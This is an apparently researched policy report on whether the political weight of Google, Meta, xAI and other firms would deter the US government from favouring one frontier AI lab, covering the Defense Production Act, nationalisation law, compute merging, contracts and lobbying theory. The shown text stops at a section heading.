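# The political influence of large technology firms on whether the US government favours one AI developer

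## Ways the government could favour one AI developer

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of US companies train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. These companies, known as developers or labs, compete for customers, researchers and above all compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run the models. The federal government buys from the labs, regulates them and now treats their models as a matter of national security. It could deal with all of them on similar terms or favour one.

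The government favours one AI developer when it gives that lab a lasting advantage over the others in ownership, compute, contracts, money or legal treatment. Contracts that every lab can win and safety rules that bind every lab, however strict, do not count.

The deterrence claim is that the US government will not favour one AI developer because the other firms are too politically powerful. Google, Meta, xAI and the large companies around them have money, lobbyists, access to the president and platforms that most Americans use. The economy also relies on their spending. An official who proposed giving OpenAI its rivals' data centres would antagonise all of them at once, so on this view no official will push the idea very far, and several US labs will keep competing.

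The claim bundles three statements, and any one of them could fail while the others hold:

1. The firms have political weight, meaning the capacity to change government decisions through money, access, expertise, public reach or the economy's dependence on them.
2. They would use that weight against favouritism, rather than save it for taxes and state AI laws, or spend it on becoming the favourite themselves.
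3. Their opposition would change the decision in a case where the president otherwise wanted to go ahead.

Lobbying records and donations can show whether large technology firms have political influence. Finding out whether they would use it to sway the government's choice between AI developers, and whether they would succeed, requires evidence about actual decisions, which is easy to misread. If the US government never favours one developer, fear of the other firms would explain that, but so would the law, the price, or a president who likes to make several suppliers compete.

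The strongest form of favouritism is nationalisation, in which the government takes ownership or full control of a lab. The next strongest is merging compute, which places several companies' chips and data centres under one developer or government project. Weaker forms are, in descending order, a single-award contract (one supplier gets all the work), a subsidy or government shareholding, and lighter legal treatment. Weaker forms generally face fewer legal obstacles, but they also harm each rival less and so give it less reason to fight. The absence of nationalisation is therefore weak evidence that large technology firms' political influence deters favouritism, since law and price would stop most attempts anyway. That influence matters more in preventing the weaker forms, where a president can act alone.

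Under partial control, the government directs some of a lab's decisions through contracts, security rules, review or shares while the lab stays private. People often confuse this with favouritism, but it could apply to every lab equally. The Cairo Review's 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how partial control could grow, starting with reporting and model evaluations, then government permission for certain deployments, then classified development work and priority access to hardware and power. In this account, outright nationalisation comes only after those measures fail or after a crisis. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) calls the security of frontier labs a national responsibility, not a private business decision. This is a call for more state involvement, which need not favour one lab. It becomes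 favouritism if only one lab gets the secure facility, the power supply and the classified work.

### The Defense Production Act

Most proposals for a government takeover of AI development rely on the Defense Production Act (DPA). Congress passed it in September 1950, early in the Korean War, and modelled it on the emergency powers of the Second World War. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress renewed only three of the Act's seven titles in 1953. Title II, which let the government requisition property, was among those that expired, so a president cannot use the DPA to confiscate a company, though people sometimes talk as if one could.

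What remains is Title I, Title III and Title VII.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept a government contract and perform it ahead of its other work. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. In practice, an agency puts a priority rating on an order. The supplier must then schedule that order before unrated ones, charge no more than it would charge anyone else, and pass the rating on to its own suppliers, who must do the same. This last requirement could give one AI developer an advantage over others. If the Pentagon gave a single lab a rated contract for a military model, the lab could place rated orders for cloud computing. The cloud company would have to serve that lab before its commercial customers, who might include every other lab.

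Under the Defense Production Act (DPA), the president need only deem a priority order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The conditions for controlling how a material moves through the civilian market are stricter, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without significant dislocation and appreciable hardship in that market. Advanced AI chips might well meet these conditions.

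The scope of "national defense" in the Defense Production Act is disputed. The statutory definition covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and the protection of critical infrastructure, which includes computer systems. Ashley Mehra of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, reads it narrowly. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) argues that presidents have mostly used the Act to get tangible goods produced in a crisis, and that it does not cover problems confined to one industry unless they have wider consequences for defence. On that reading, President Biden exceeded the Act in 2023 when he used it to make AI developers report on their models. The same reading is a weaker objection to a president using the Act to obtain computing power for the armed forces, which looks much closer to the Act's purpose. In February 2026, defence officials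 threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in a dispute over military use of its models.

Title III lets the government support companies that expand the supply of something essential to defence, through loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. The president must notify Congress before making loans or guarantees that total more than $50 million, and needs an act of Congress for purchases or subsidies above that amount to meet a given shortfall. The fund that pays for this support may carry over at most $750 million in uncommitted money each year. The $50 million thresholds are small next to the billions of dollars the industry spends on data centres, so on paper Title III could do little to favour one developer.

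Presidents can waive many of the statutory requirements for financing under the Defense Production Act, and they do. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) describes an order by President Trump that waives the requirements to speed up spending on oil production, refining and transport. Colin Grabow of the libertarian Cato Institute argues in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that the Act has become a general tool with which administrations of both parties subsidise industries they like. His complaint is about favoured industries. Favouring one company within an industry would go further, but the financing power doesn't require the government to fund every competitor once it funds one.

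Title VII contains definitions and miscellaneous powers, of which voluntary agreements matter most here. Competitors that agreed to divide up chips or pool research would normally risk an antitrust suit. Under a voluntary agreement, the government convenes them, the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission monitor the meetings, and participants gain a defence against antitrust claims for what they do within the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used one in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. For AI, this would be the least coercive way to combine compute, and it would give rivals the most say because a firm that disliked the terms could stay out.

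These powers are in force but due to expire on 11 December 2026. Congress has always given the Act an expiry date, and lately it has renewed it for short periods. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then revived it until 30 January 2026 and later extended it until 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The latest extension, to 11 December, is a clause in a stopgap spending law (Congressional Record, 2026). President Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*. Government funding also runs out on 11 December, and Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists another round of temporary extensions among the likelier outcomes.

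If the Defense Production Act lapsed, the government would keep the power to let willing firms cooperate but lose the power to put one customer ahead of another. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists four sections that have no expiry date, including the one on voluntary agreements. A president might still be able to replace some of the lost power by executive order. The first President Bush reproduced parts of the Act that way when it was out of force during the Gulf War of 1991.

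A longer renewal of the Act could shift the balance between its titles. In April 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031. The bill would confine priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, but presidents readily declare national emergencies, so this limit would be weaker than it appears. The bill would mostly loosen the limits on spending. It would double the $50 million threshold, allow larger purchases and subsidies without an act of Congress, and let the fund carry over $2 billion. But it would remove the president's power to waive the notices to Congress on loans and guarantees, and it would set terms for buying shares. As of mid-August the Senate had no companion bill.

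Officials can also use the Act as leverage without invoking it. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, and the administration wanted him back. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* relays a Washington Post report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy discussed using the Act to pressure Nvidia's board. The Act contains no power to appoint a chief executive, but one official suggested that the government could force Nvidia to shift production to military projects, which would have cut into its profits. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said that the board saw no threat. Nobody disputes that Trump himself pressured the board, and Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law* notes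 that he confirmed phoning in to a board meeting. If the Post's account is right, officials wanted to interfere because Nvidia is so important to the economy, whereas the deterrence claim assumes that such importance discourages interference.

### Nationalisation

No statute gives the president a general power to take over a company. He would need Congress to pass one or would have to claim that the Constitution already gives him the power. President Truman made that claim when he seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer.

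In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the nation's steel mills because the steelworkers' union was about to strike. Truman reported the seizure to Congress and invited it to overrule him, but it took no action. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president needed authority from an act of Congress or the Constitution to seize the mills, and that neither gave it to him. Congress had considered including a seizure power in its 1947 labour law but left it out.

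Courts since then have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. It holds that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, weakest when the action goes against Congress's expressed or implied will, and somewhere in between when Congress has been silent, which Jackson called a zone of twilight. A takeover of OpenAI by executive order would probably fall into the middle or weakest category.

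Truman had stronger statutory powers to seize private property in 1952 than a president has now. Title II of the Defense Production Act (DPA) was still in force, although his lawyers told the Supreme Court that its procedure was too cumbersome and slow. Congress let it expire the following year. A provision of the Selective Service Act of 1948 is still law. It allows the president to take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a priority order for goods that the armed forces need. Lawyers could dispute whether a language model counts as such a good and a data centre as such a plant. Even if both do, the president could use this power only after a lab refused an order, so a lab could avoid seizure under it by accepting the order.

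*Youngstown* limits presidents who act alone, but it doesn't prevent Congress from passing a nationalisation law. The Cairo Review essay quotes a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence, and interprets it as contingency planning.

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Courts generally define this as the property's fair market value at the time of the taking. The rule covers personal property as well as land, and the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984, so a lab's model weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model) would very likely count. The rule also applies to temporary control. After the government seized coal mines during the Second World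 War to prevent a strike, the Court made it pay one owner for operating losses during the seizure. If a law authorises the taking, the owner usually cannot block it in court and can only sue for compensation. Judges can order the government to end a seizure that no law authorises, as they did in *Youngstown*.

Until recently, the market value of a leading AI lab was set in private funding rounds. Anthropic then listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and closed its first day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. A president might hope to pay for the company from the Defense Production Act (DPA) budget, but its closing value was some 58 times the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request of about $30.4 billion for all DPA activities. That request is already far above the norm, since Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion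 for the Act in total since fiscal 2020. Anthropic's value fell from about $2 trillion to $1.75 trillion during that first day, a drop about eight times the size of the request.

Despite these figures, Congress could fund the purchase in a severe enough emergency. In 2020 it passed a pandemic relief package of about $2.2 trillion in a matter of weeks, and the purchase would give the government an asset with real income (Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter). But the price is too high for the government to nationalise the company quietly from existing funds. The government also can't be sure of keeping the company's staff, because it can condemn buildings, chips and weights but not researchers, who could resign the next day and go to work for Google.

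The Cairo Review essay adds liability, intellectual property, antitrust and the labs' complicated cloud and energy contracts to the list of difficulties, and concludes that the United States "is not close to formal nationalization today". These are good reasons, and none of them depends on whether Google or Meta objects.

### Merging compute

A government could help one lab pull ahead without owning it, by giving it more computing power than anyone else has. The quickest way to do that is to use existing chips.

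OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs that people most often imagine as the government's choice, have relied mainly on rented computing capacity. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta own most US AI compute. Google designs its own AI chips and uses them in its own data centres, Microsoft and Amazon run the two largest cloud businesses, and Meta builds mainly for itself. xAI has its Colossus data centres in Memphis and, since its merger with SpaceX in February 2026, a wealthy parent company. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) gives the combined company's value at the time as $1.25 trillion. By late November its market value was about $1.95 trillion, more than Anthropic's.

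Any large merger of compute in favour of OpenAI or Anthropic must therefore take capacity from the data centres of Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon. New construction could avoid this, but it takes years and competes for the same chips and electricity. Google, Meta and xAI train frontier models themselves, so every chip they gave up would slow their own work and speed up a competitor's. The deterrence claim is most plausible for this kind of merger, because few companies would lose, their losses would be very large, and it would be clear who gained.

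The government would rely on Title I of the Defense Production Act, which would be easier to apply to some of these firms than others. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a rated order for something it does not normally supply. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would struggle to use that exception because they sell computing time to outsiders every day. A company that keeps its chips for its own models has a better case for refusing. To reach those chips, the government would need its allocation power, which lets it order companies to set capacity aside for later defence work, or to take or stop particular actions. Presidents have rarely used this power since the Cold War, and a directive telling Meta to run a competitor's training job would immediately be challenged in court.

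Compensation would cover only part of the owner's loss. Under Title I the owner gets the price of the service, and if the government took a whole data centre the owner would get its market value. Neither sum covers the loss the owner would mind most, its position in the AI race, because just compensation normally excludes the wider business losses that follow from a taking. Customers who rented the same machines could get nothing. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court denied compensation to a company that had a contract to buy steel plate at a good price when the government requisitioned the mill's entire output for the First World War. The Court held that the government had taken the steel and only frustrated the contract. A small lab might be in much the same position if its cloud provider had to give its capacity to a developer the government favoured.

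The owners of compute would not all be harmed in the same way, because several of them own shares in the labs that would benefit and sell those labs computing power. Amazon and Google were early investors in Anthropic and are among its main suppliers of computing power. Microsoft came out of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 with about a quarter of the company, and OpenAI is one of its largest cloud customers. Anthropic also raised $26 billion in a private placement alongside its listing, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists the buyers as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Microsoft therefore owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google owns part of a company whose models compete with its own.

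If the Pentagon gave Anthropic priority access to the country's cloud capacity, the effects would differ across the large technology firms. Amazon might not object much, because its servers would stay full, the customer paying for them would have government backing, and its shares in Anthropic would presumably rise, though some of its other customers would be angry. Google would gain as an investor and cloud provider but lose as a developer, and it is not obvious from outside which interest would prevail within the company. Microsoft has invested in two competing developers. Meta and xAI, which were not among the buyers in the placement, have much less to offset the damage. The coalition that the deterrence claim relies on might therefore include only two or three firms, and a president could shrink it further by letting the cloud companies keep ownership and paying them well.

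A technology firm that owns part of an AI developer may still act against that developer's interests. When the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026, press reports suggested that the cloud division of Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and provides it with computing services, had alerted officials to the weakness that prompted the restriction. The Cairo Review essay concludes that labs, cloud providers and government may end up sharing control over model releases.

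### Contracts, money and legal treatment

Different legal limits apply to a single-award contract, because the government is acting only as a buyer. It can choose its supplier within the contracting rules, chiefly the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, which calls for full and open competition. The exceptions are broad. An agency may go to one supplier if only one can do the job, if the need is urgent, if it wants to keep a supplier in business for a future emergency, or if the head of the agency finds that the public interest requires it. The Pentagon can also use "other transactions", agreements outside the normal contracting rules that it often chooses for new technology. A successful prototype under such an agreement can lead to a production deal with no further competition.

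Rivals can challenge a contract award without any political influence. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. The Government Accountability Office has 100 days to decide, and a timely protest normally freezes the contract in the meantime. Awards made through other transaction agreements are harder to protest. If a lab defeats an award to a single developer through a legal challenge, it will look to outsiders as if political influence had deterred the government.

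An exclusive federal contract would matter less financially than it used to. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, so a contract worth $1 billion a year would add about 1.5 per cent. The developer might benefit more from classified data, staff with security clearances, a place inside military systems that later suppliers have to fit around, and a priority rating if the Pentagon attached one. A priority rating can turn a contract into a milder version of merged compute.

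A subsidy needs an appropriation from Congress or a funded statute such as Title III. A shareholding should need the same, but the government has bought shares without clear legal authority. It already owns part of Intel, the chipmaker, and in 2026 Trump raised the idea of public stakes in the leading AI labs. The Pentagon has bought stakes in several of its key suppliers. Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, finds that the Pentagon has never stated a legal basis for these stakes and that the likely justifications do not hold up. A weak legal basis restrains the government only if somebody with standing sues, and a company that has just taken the government's money is unlikely to. A competitor might sue if it could show that the stake harmed it.

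Price is a firmer limit, because a tenth of Anthropic at its first closing price would cost about $175 billion, nearly six times the Pentagon's whole DPA request. If the government wanted shares in a lab, it would more likely ask for them in return for something other than cash, such as a loan guarantee, federal land for a data centre or a regulatory approval. If it then held shares in only one lab, it would have a financial reason to favour that lab in other decisions.

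Lighter legal treatment is the cheapest kind of favour for the government to give and the hardest to see. One developer might get an export licence in a week while a rival waits a year, get a quick permit for a power plant, have a merger cleared with little antitrust scrutiny, or be allowed to skip a pre-release review. The government can do this through ordinary executive discretion. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, and the export control statute bars most challenges to licensing decisions. A rival that notices the favour therefore has few places to complain except to politicians.

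Such favours are also the easiest to undo, because a decision not to prosecute does not make the conduct legal. A later administration can bring the case if the statute of limitations has not expired, state attorneys general can bring their own, and competitors can sue under federal antitrust law for three times their losses even if the Justice Department takes no action.

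## What theories of lobbying predict

A rival developer can challenge a contract award in court, but it can contest most of the favours that are easier to grant only through politics. Economists and political scientists have long disagreed about how firms influence governments. Most of their theories are about conflicts between business and the public, so each needs some adapting before it yields a prediction about favouring one AI developer, where the conflict is between firms.

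### Structural power

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a "privileged position" in market democracies. Governments need growth and jobs to win elections, but private managers decide how much to invest and whom to hire. Officials therefore avoid policies that would make managers cut back, even if nobody lobbies or threatens them. Structural power is the influence a firm has without lobbying because officials fear that harming it would hurt the economy or weaken the military.

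Lindblom's theory of structural power holds that governments avoid policies that would discourage business investment. This should protect rival developers best against a seizure of compute. If the government gave OpenAI control of Google's and Meta's data centres, every company planning a data centre would worry about losing its own, and investment would probably fall. Awarding a contract to a single developer would worry investors much less. Structural power is therefore strongest against the kinds of favouritism that legal limits and high costs already make unlikely.

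Lindblom's theory has weaknesses even there. A lab that stopped building data centres in protest would fall behind its competitors, so it might keep spending whatever the government did. The chosen lab invests too, so officials who worry about the economy might rescue it at its rivals' expense. Critics of Lindblom complained that he treated business as a bloc when executives often disagree. An essay in The Public Interest contrasts his view with pluralism, which holds that business is one interest group among many and that its power varies with public opinion, the economy and the skill of particular companies. On the pluralist view, the outcome depends on who supports and who opposes a particular favour.

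### The government's price

Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, modelled that kind of contest for tariffs. In their model, industry lobbies offer politicians contributions that depend on which policy they choose. The politicians then choose the policy that maximises

G = (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) + aW

- G is the politicians' own welfare.
- C₁ to Cₙ are the contributions that the n organised lobbies would pay under a given policy.
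- W is the total welfare of voters under that policy.
- a is the weight that politicians put on a dollar of voters' welfare relative to a dollar of contributions. If a is zero, only contributions count, and as a rises, money buys less.

Grossman and Helpman concentrate on an equilibrium in which each lobby bids truthfully, so a lobby that values one policy at $10 million more than another offers $10 million more for it. Matilde Bombardini adapted the model so that individual firms, rather than whole industries, decide whether to lobby and how much to pay. Her version is closer to the AI case.

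In an invented example, a favour is worth 100 to the chosen lab, costs each of four rivals 40 and gives the public 30. Here a equals 1, and W covers only people outside the five firms, so the firms' gains and losses are counted once, through what they offer.

| Invented case | For the favour | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone lobbies in full | 130 | 160 | Fails |
| Each rival spends half of what it stands to lose | 130 | 80 | Passes |
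| One rival stays out | 130 | 120 | Passes |
| The lab pays one rival 40 in cash to stay out | 90 | 120 | Fails |

If everyone lobbies in full, the favour would pass only if the public benefit exceeded 60. But the rivals win only if together they spend more than about 81 per cent of what they stand to lose.

The last row shows that buying off a rival is difficult. Any cash the lab pays the rival reduces what the lab can offer the government, and any cash taxpayers pay reduces the public benefit by the same amount. The government would do better to offer something that is worth 40 to the rival and that officials lose little by granting, such as a quick permit or a dropped investigation.

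All of this assumes that officials value a dollar of contributions as much as a dollar of public benefit. Goldberg and Maggi, in *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation*, tested the model on US trade protection data from 1983 and estimated that the government gave welfare between 50 and 88 times the weight of contributions. With a weight of 50, a public benefit of slightly over 1.2 would overcome the rivals in the first row. Officials' beliefs about the national interest would then matter far more than contributions.

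The original model, however, includes firms' profits in W. Counted this way, the favour lowers total welfare by 30, because the rivals lose 160 while everyone else gains 130. A government with a weight of 50 would refuse it even if no rival lobbied, so an observer might wrongly attribute the refusal to the rivals' political influence.

The model also leaves out much of what a president does. In *Protection for Sale: Agenda-setting and Ratification in the Presence of Lobbying*, Song (2008) objects that the model gives lobbies full power to set the agenda, although in US trade policy the executive proposes and Congress ratifies. A president who already wants to favour a lab may never invite competing bids. An estimate based on tariffs in 1983 is also weak evidence about how officials would weigh money against security in a dispute over AI.

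### Free-riding among the rivals

Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why groups with a common interest often fail to act on it. If every member benefits whether or not it contributes, each has a reason to leave the contributing to others. Large groups in which each member has little at stake rarely organise unless they can compel members or reward them separately. Small groups do better because each member's effort visibly changes the result. By this reasoning, the public won't lobby over the 30 it has at stake, but four rivals with 40 each at stake might.

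Four firms can still free-ride, because a blocked favour protects all of them, including any that did nothing. In the example, the opposition's lead is 30, so one rival could hold back almost that much and the opposition would still win. If two rivals each hold back 30, opposition falls to 100 and the favour passes. Leading the fight against the president also puts a firm's own contracts and licences at risk.

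Olson noted that in small groups the member with the most at stake tends to carry a disproportionate share of the burden. Opposition to the government favouring one developer therefore depends heavily on whether the firm with the most to lose has mixed interests, as Google might if the government chose Anthropic, in which it owns shares.

Fierce competitors sometimes cooperate, as when General Motors, Ford and DaimlerChrysler joined Toyota, Honda and Nissan in a case against US steel duties. But none of those carmakers could hope to benefit from the duties, whereas an AI lab can hope to become the government's favourite. It may therefore prefer competing for that favour to arguing that no lab should have it.

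### Who can say no

George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Policy is generally harder to change when there are more veto players and their preferences are further apart. An ordinary US law normally needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president.

Companies, however rich, have no veto of their own and need a veto player, someone whose agreement a policy requires, to act for them. Their influence therefore depends on how the government proposes to favour a developer. Nationalising a lab or paying for a large subsidy would normally take an act of Congress. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so the developer's rivals could block one by persuading 41 senators. The executive branch can grant an export licence or drop an antitrust case on its own, so rivals would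 have to persuade the same people who want to grant the favour.

Once a president has granted a favour, it becomes the status quo, and the veto players protect it. Congress can legislate against it, but the president can veto the bill. Rivals could have stopped a law granting the same favour with 41 senators, but overriding the veto would take 67, plus two-thirds of the House, so they might do better to wait for the next president.

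### Public attention

Culpepper (2011) argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares about an issue. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Voters rarely cared about these rules, so parties mostly ignored them and organised managers shaped them. He attributes the managers' success to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference to them, rather than to campaign donations.

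The managers in Culpepper's cases mostly wanted the same thing, whereas a dispute over an AI favour would set the chosen lab against its rivals. If the dispute stayed quiet, both sides would have skilled lobbyists, and officials would probably defer to whichever firm they already relied on for technical advice. If it became prominent, both sides would lose influence and voters' views would count for more. The rivals would then be less able to deter the favour, but the chosen lab wouldn't necessarily benefit, since voters might dislike a government-backed AI company even more than rivals such as Google do.

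Firms and politicians can also try to change how much attention an issue gets. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business* (2021), which introduces a set of articles on Culpepper's theory, treats this salience as something people construct rather than a fixed property of a policy area. For example, a rival could turn an obscure licence into a scandal about cronyism, or a president could call it a matter of national survival. In *Quiet politics in tumultuous times*, his commentary on those articles, Culpepper concluded that quiet politics still seemed "alive and well" despite the rise of populism.

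Smith (2000), in *American Business and Political Power*, found that a united business community loses in Congress unless the public supports it, which suggests that even an alliance of most of the technology industry could lose. He examined postwar lawmaking, and used the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents firms across many industries, to study the issues that unite business. These issues, including tax rates, air pollution and product liability, also attract the most media coverage. Smith argues that voters then learn enough to hold their representatives to account, which makes representatives more responsive to them. Corporations gain most when they work with think tanks and similar groups to shape public opinion beforehand.

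Government favouritism towards one AI lab would divide businesses, so Smith's result applies only indirectly. But his mechanism could work against a public alliance of Google, Meta and xAI, because the alliance would make news and many voters distrust its members. The alliance would need an argument with wider appeal than its members' own losses, such as the danger of a government-backed monopoly.

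### What happened on 98 issues

Most famous lobbying cases are famous because somebody won, which makes them a biased sample. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) avoided that bias in *Lobbying and Policy Change* by sampling the issues lobbyists were working on. They drew organisations from federal lobbying reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from trade with China to Medicaid payments for clinical social workers in nursing facilities. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into 214 "sides", and followed each issue for about four years.

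Policy stayed the same on 68 of the 98 issues after two years and on 58 after four. Of the 40 issues where policy had changed by then, 27 saw significant change and 13 saw modest change. Rivals opposing a new favour to one AI developer would be defending the status quo, so the tendency for policy to stay the same would help them.

Baumgartner and colleagues found little relationship between a side's total resources and its success in lobbying. The correlation was 0.08, too weak to distinguish from chance, and they estimate that resources explain less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. One reason is that wealthy groups often opposed each other. Rich organisations also worked alongside poor ones, and everyone on a side won or lost together.

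One side had far more resources than the other on only 19 issues. Defenders of the status quo won on six of the seven issues where they had the advantage, and challengers got a change on five of the twelve where they had it. In a statistical model that held other factors constant, moving defenders from the 20th to the 80th percentile of relative resources raised their chance of success after two years from 76 to 94 per cent. The effect was weaker after four years.

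The president's position had a larger effect than money. With other factors at typical values, the status quo had an 88 per cent chance of surviving two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and 29 per cent if it was. The second figure rests on only twelve issues, seven of which changed significantly within two years. Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015), in *Partners in Advocacy*, report from the same data that the side with more high-level government allies won 78 per cent of the time, while the side that gave more campaign money through political action committees won 50 per cent of the time.

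In one of the 98 issues, a president overrode powerful firms. Drug companies opposed a proposal to let manufacturers make generic AIDS drugs for Africa without paying licence fees. They had more resources than the citizen groups that supported it, and Congress dropped the proposal from a trade bill. President Clinton then put it into effect by executive order.

Industries can also wait for a president they oppose to leave office. In 1997 the Interior Department's top lawyer ruled that mining companies could have only one processing site for each mineral claim. The industry tried to overturn the ruling in Congress, but by the end of 1999 it had won only an exemption for one large mine. President George W. Bush's appointees later rescinded the policy.

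These results count against the deterrence claim where the president has already decided to favour a lab, but they aren't conclusive. Mahoney and Baumgartner argue that officials take the lead on issues where they see strong support and expect to win, so part of the president's apparent power may come from choosing those issues. If fear of Google and Meta made a president drop a plan to favour a lab before anyone lobbied over it, the plan would probably not appear in the sample. The sample may also undercount disputes that involve only agencies or courts, where many of the favours that are easier to grant would be decided.

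### Research on AI companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is vulnerable to capture because innovation is fast, regulators lack information and resources are concentrated in a few firms. Policymakers who know they lack expertise ask for help from companies that have both the expertise and an interest in the outcome.

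For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts about how AI companies influence policy in the United States. In 15 of 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider. Advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and information management in 9. The status that officials attach to the industry and influence over the media each came up in 7. These counts do not measure how often each method changes a decision.

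The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would leave AI with weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasise certain goals. The labs often want similar things on those questions. Agenda-setting could help rivals keep officials from considering whether to favour one lab, but it could equally help one lab persuade officials that national security requires a single project. A lab that supplies the Pentagon's technical advisers could do this without outspending Meta.

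In a larger study, researchers from four universities used news coverage of major AI events to identify 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* gives examples that include large political donations and public officials who own shares in regulated companies. Such shares could give an official a personal reason to prefer one lab. News reports are useful for finding methods of influence but are poor evidence of how well those methods work, because reporters seldom write about lobbying that fails.

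Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, reject the idea that governments and AI companies are simply adversaries. They describe four relationships:

- Governments strengthen companies by subsidising them, shielding them from antitrust law, promoting them as national champions or giving them priority for chips and energy.
- Governments weaken companies through fines, export controls, limits on access to compute or a requirement to use state-run data centres.
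- Companies strengthen governments by supplying military and surveillance tools and by raising economic output.
- Companies weaken governments by resisting regulation, threatening to relocate or keeping their models closed to outside scrutiny.

Several of these can apply to one company at once. A lab whose models improve military planning gives the government a reason to support it, and gains leverage as the government grows more dependent on it. The lab then has, as a single firm, the structural power that Lindblom described for business as a whole. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they have no quantitative measure of power and do not model how each party responds to the other's moves. They also treat companies mainly in relation to the state, and say little about how one company would react if the state strengthened another.

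### When the deterrence claim should fail

Together, these theories suggest four conditions under which the rivals' political weight should stop protecting them:

1. A security emergency. If officials believe that backing one lab would prevent a military defeat or a catastrophic attack, the public benefit they see can outweigh everything the rivals offer. Structural power may also change sides, because officials now fear the cost of leaving the strongest lab without help.
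2. High public attention. Firms lose their usual advantage when voters care about an issue. Rivals can still win if voters agree with them, but then public opinion has stopped the favour, and the firms' influence has mattered only as far as they helped to form that opinion.
3. Rivals that free-ride or accept a side deal. In the invented example, the loss of one rival out of four is enough. Shares in the chosen lab, cloud contracts with it, or a separate favour from the government could each keep a firm quiet.
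4. A president who can act alone. If a favour needs no new law or money, rivals cannot use Congress to block it in advance, and they would need two-thirds of both chambers to reverse it over a veto.

An emergency would tend to bring several of these about at once. It would attract public attention and let the president invoke powers that are hard to use in ordinary times. Each rival would also find it harder to publicly oppose a defence measure.

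The deterrence claim should hold best for a peacetime bill to merge compute, because each rival could try to stop it in several committees and both chambers. It should be weakest for a series of small executive favours to one lab, because no single favour would harm a rival enough to justify a fight with the president.

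## What scenarios and simulation exercises assume about rival firms

The US government has never merged the compute of competing AI labs, so there is no record of how the losing firms would react. Forecasters have instead written detailed scenarios of how a merger might happen, and some groups have run games in which people act out the decisions. The best-known scenario includes a forced transfer of chips from five labs to a sixth. In it, the president overcomes the rivals' resistance by offering their chief executives a share of control.

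### Calls for a national project

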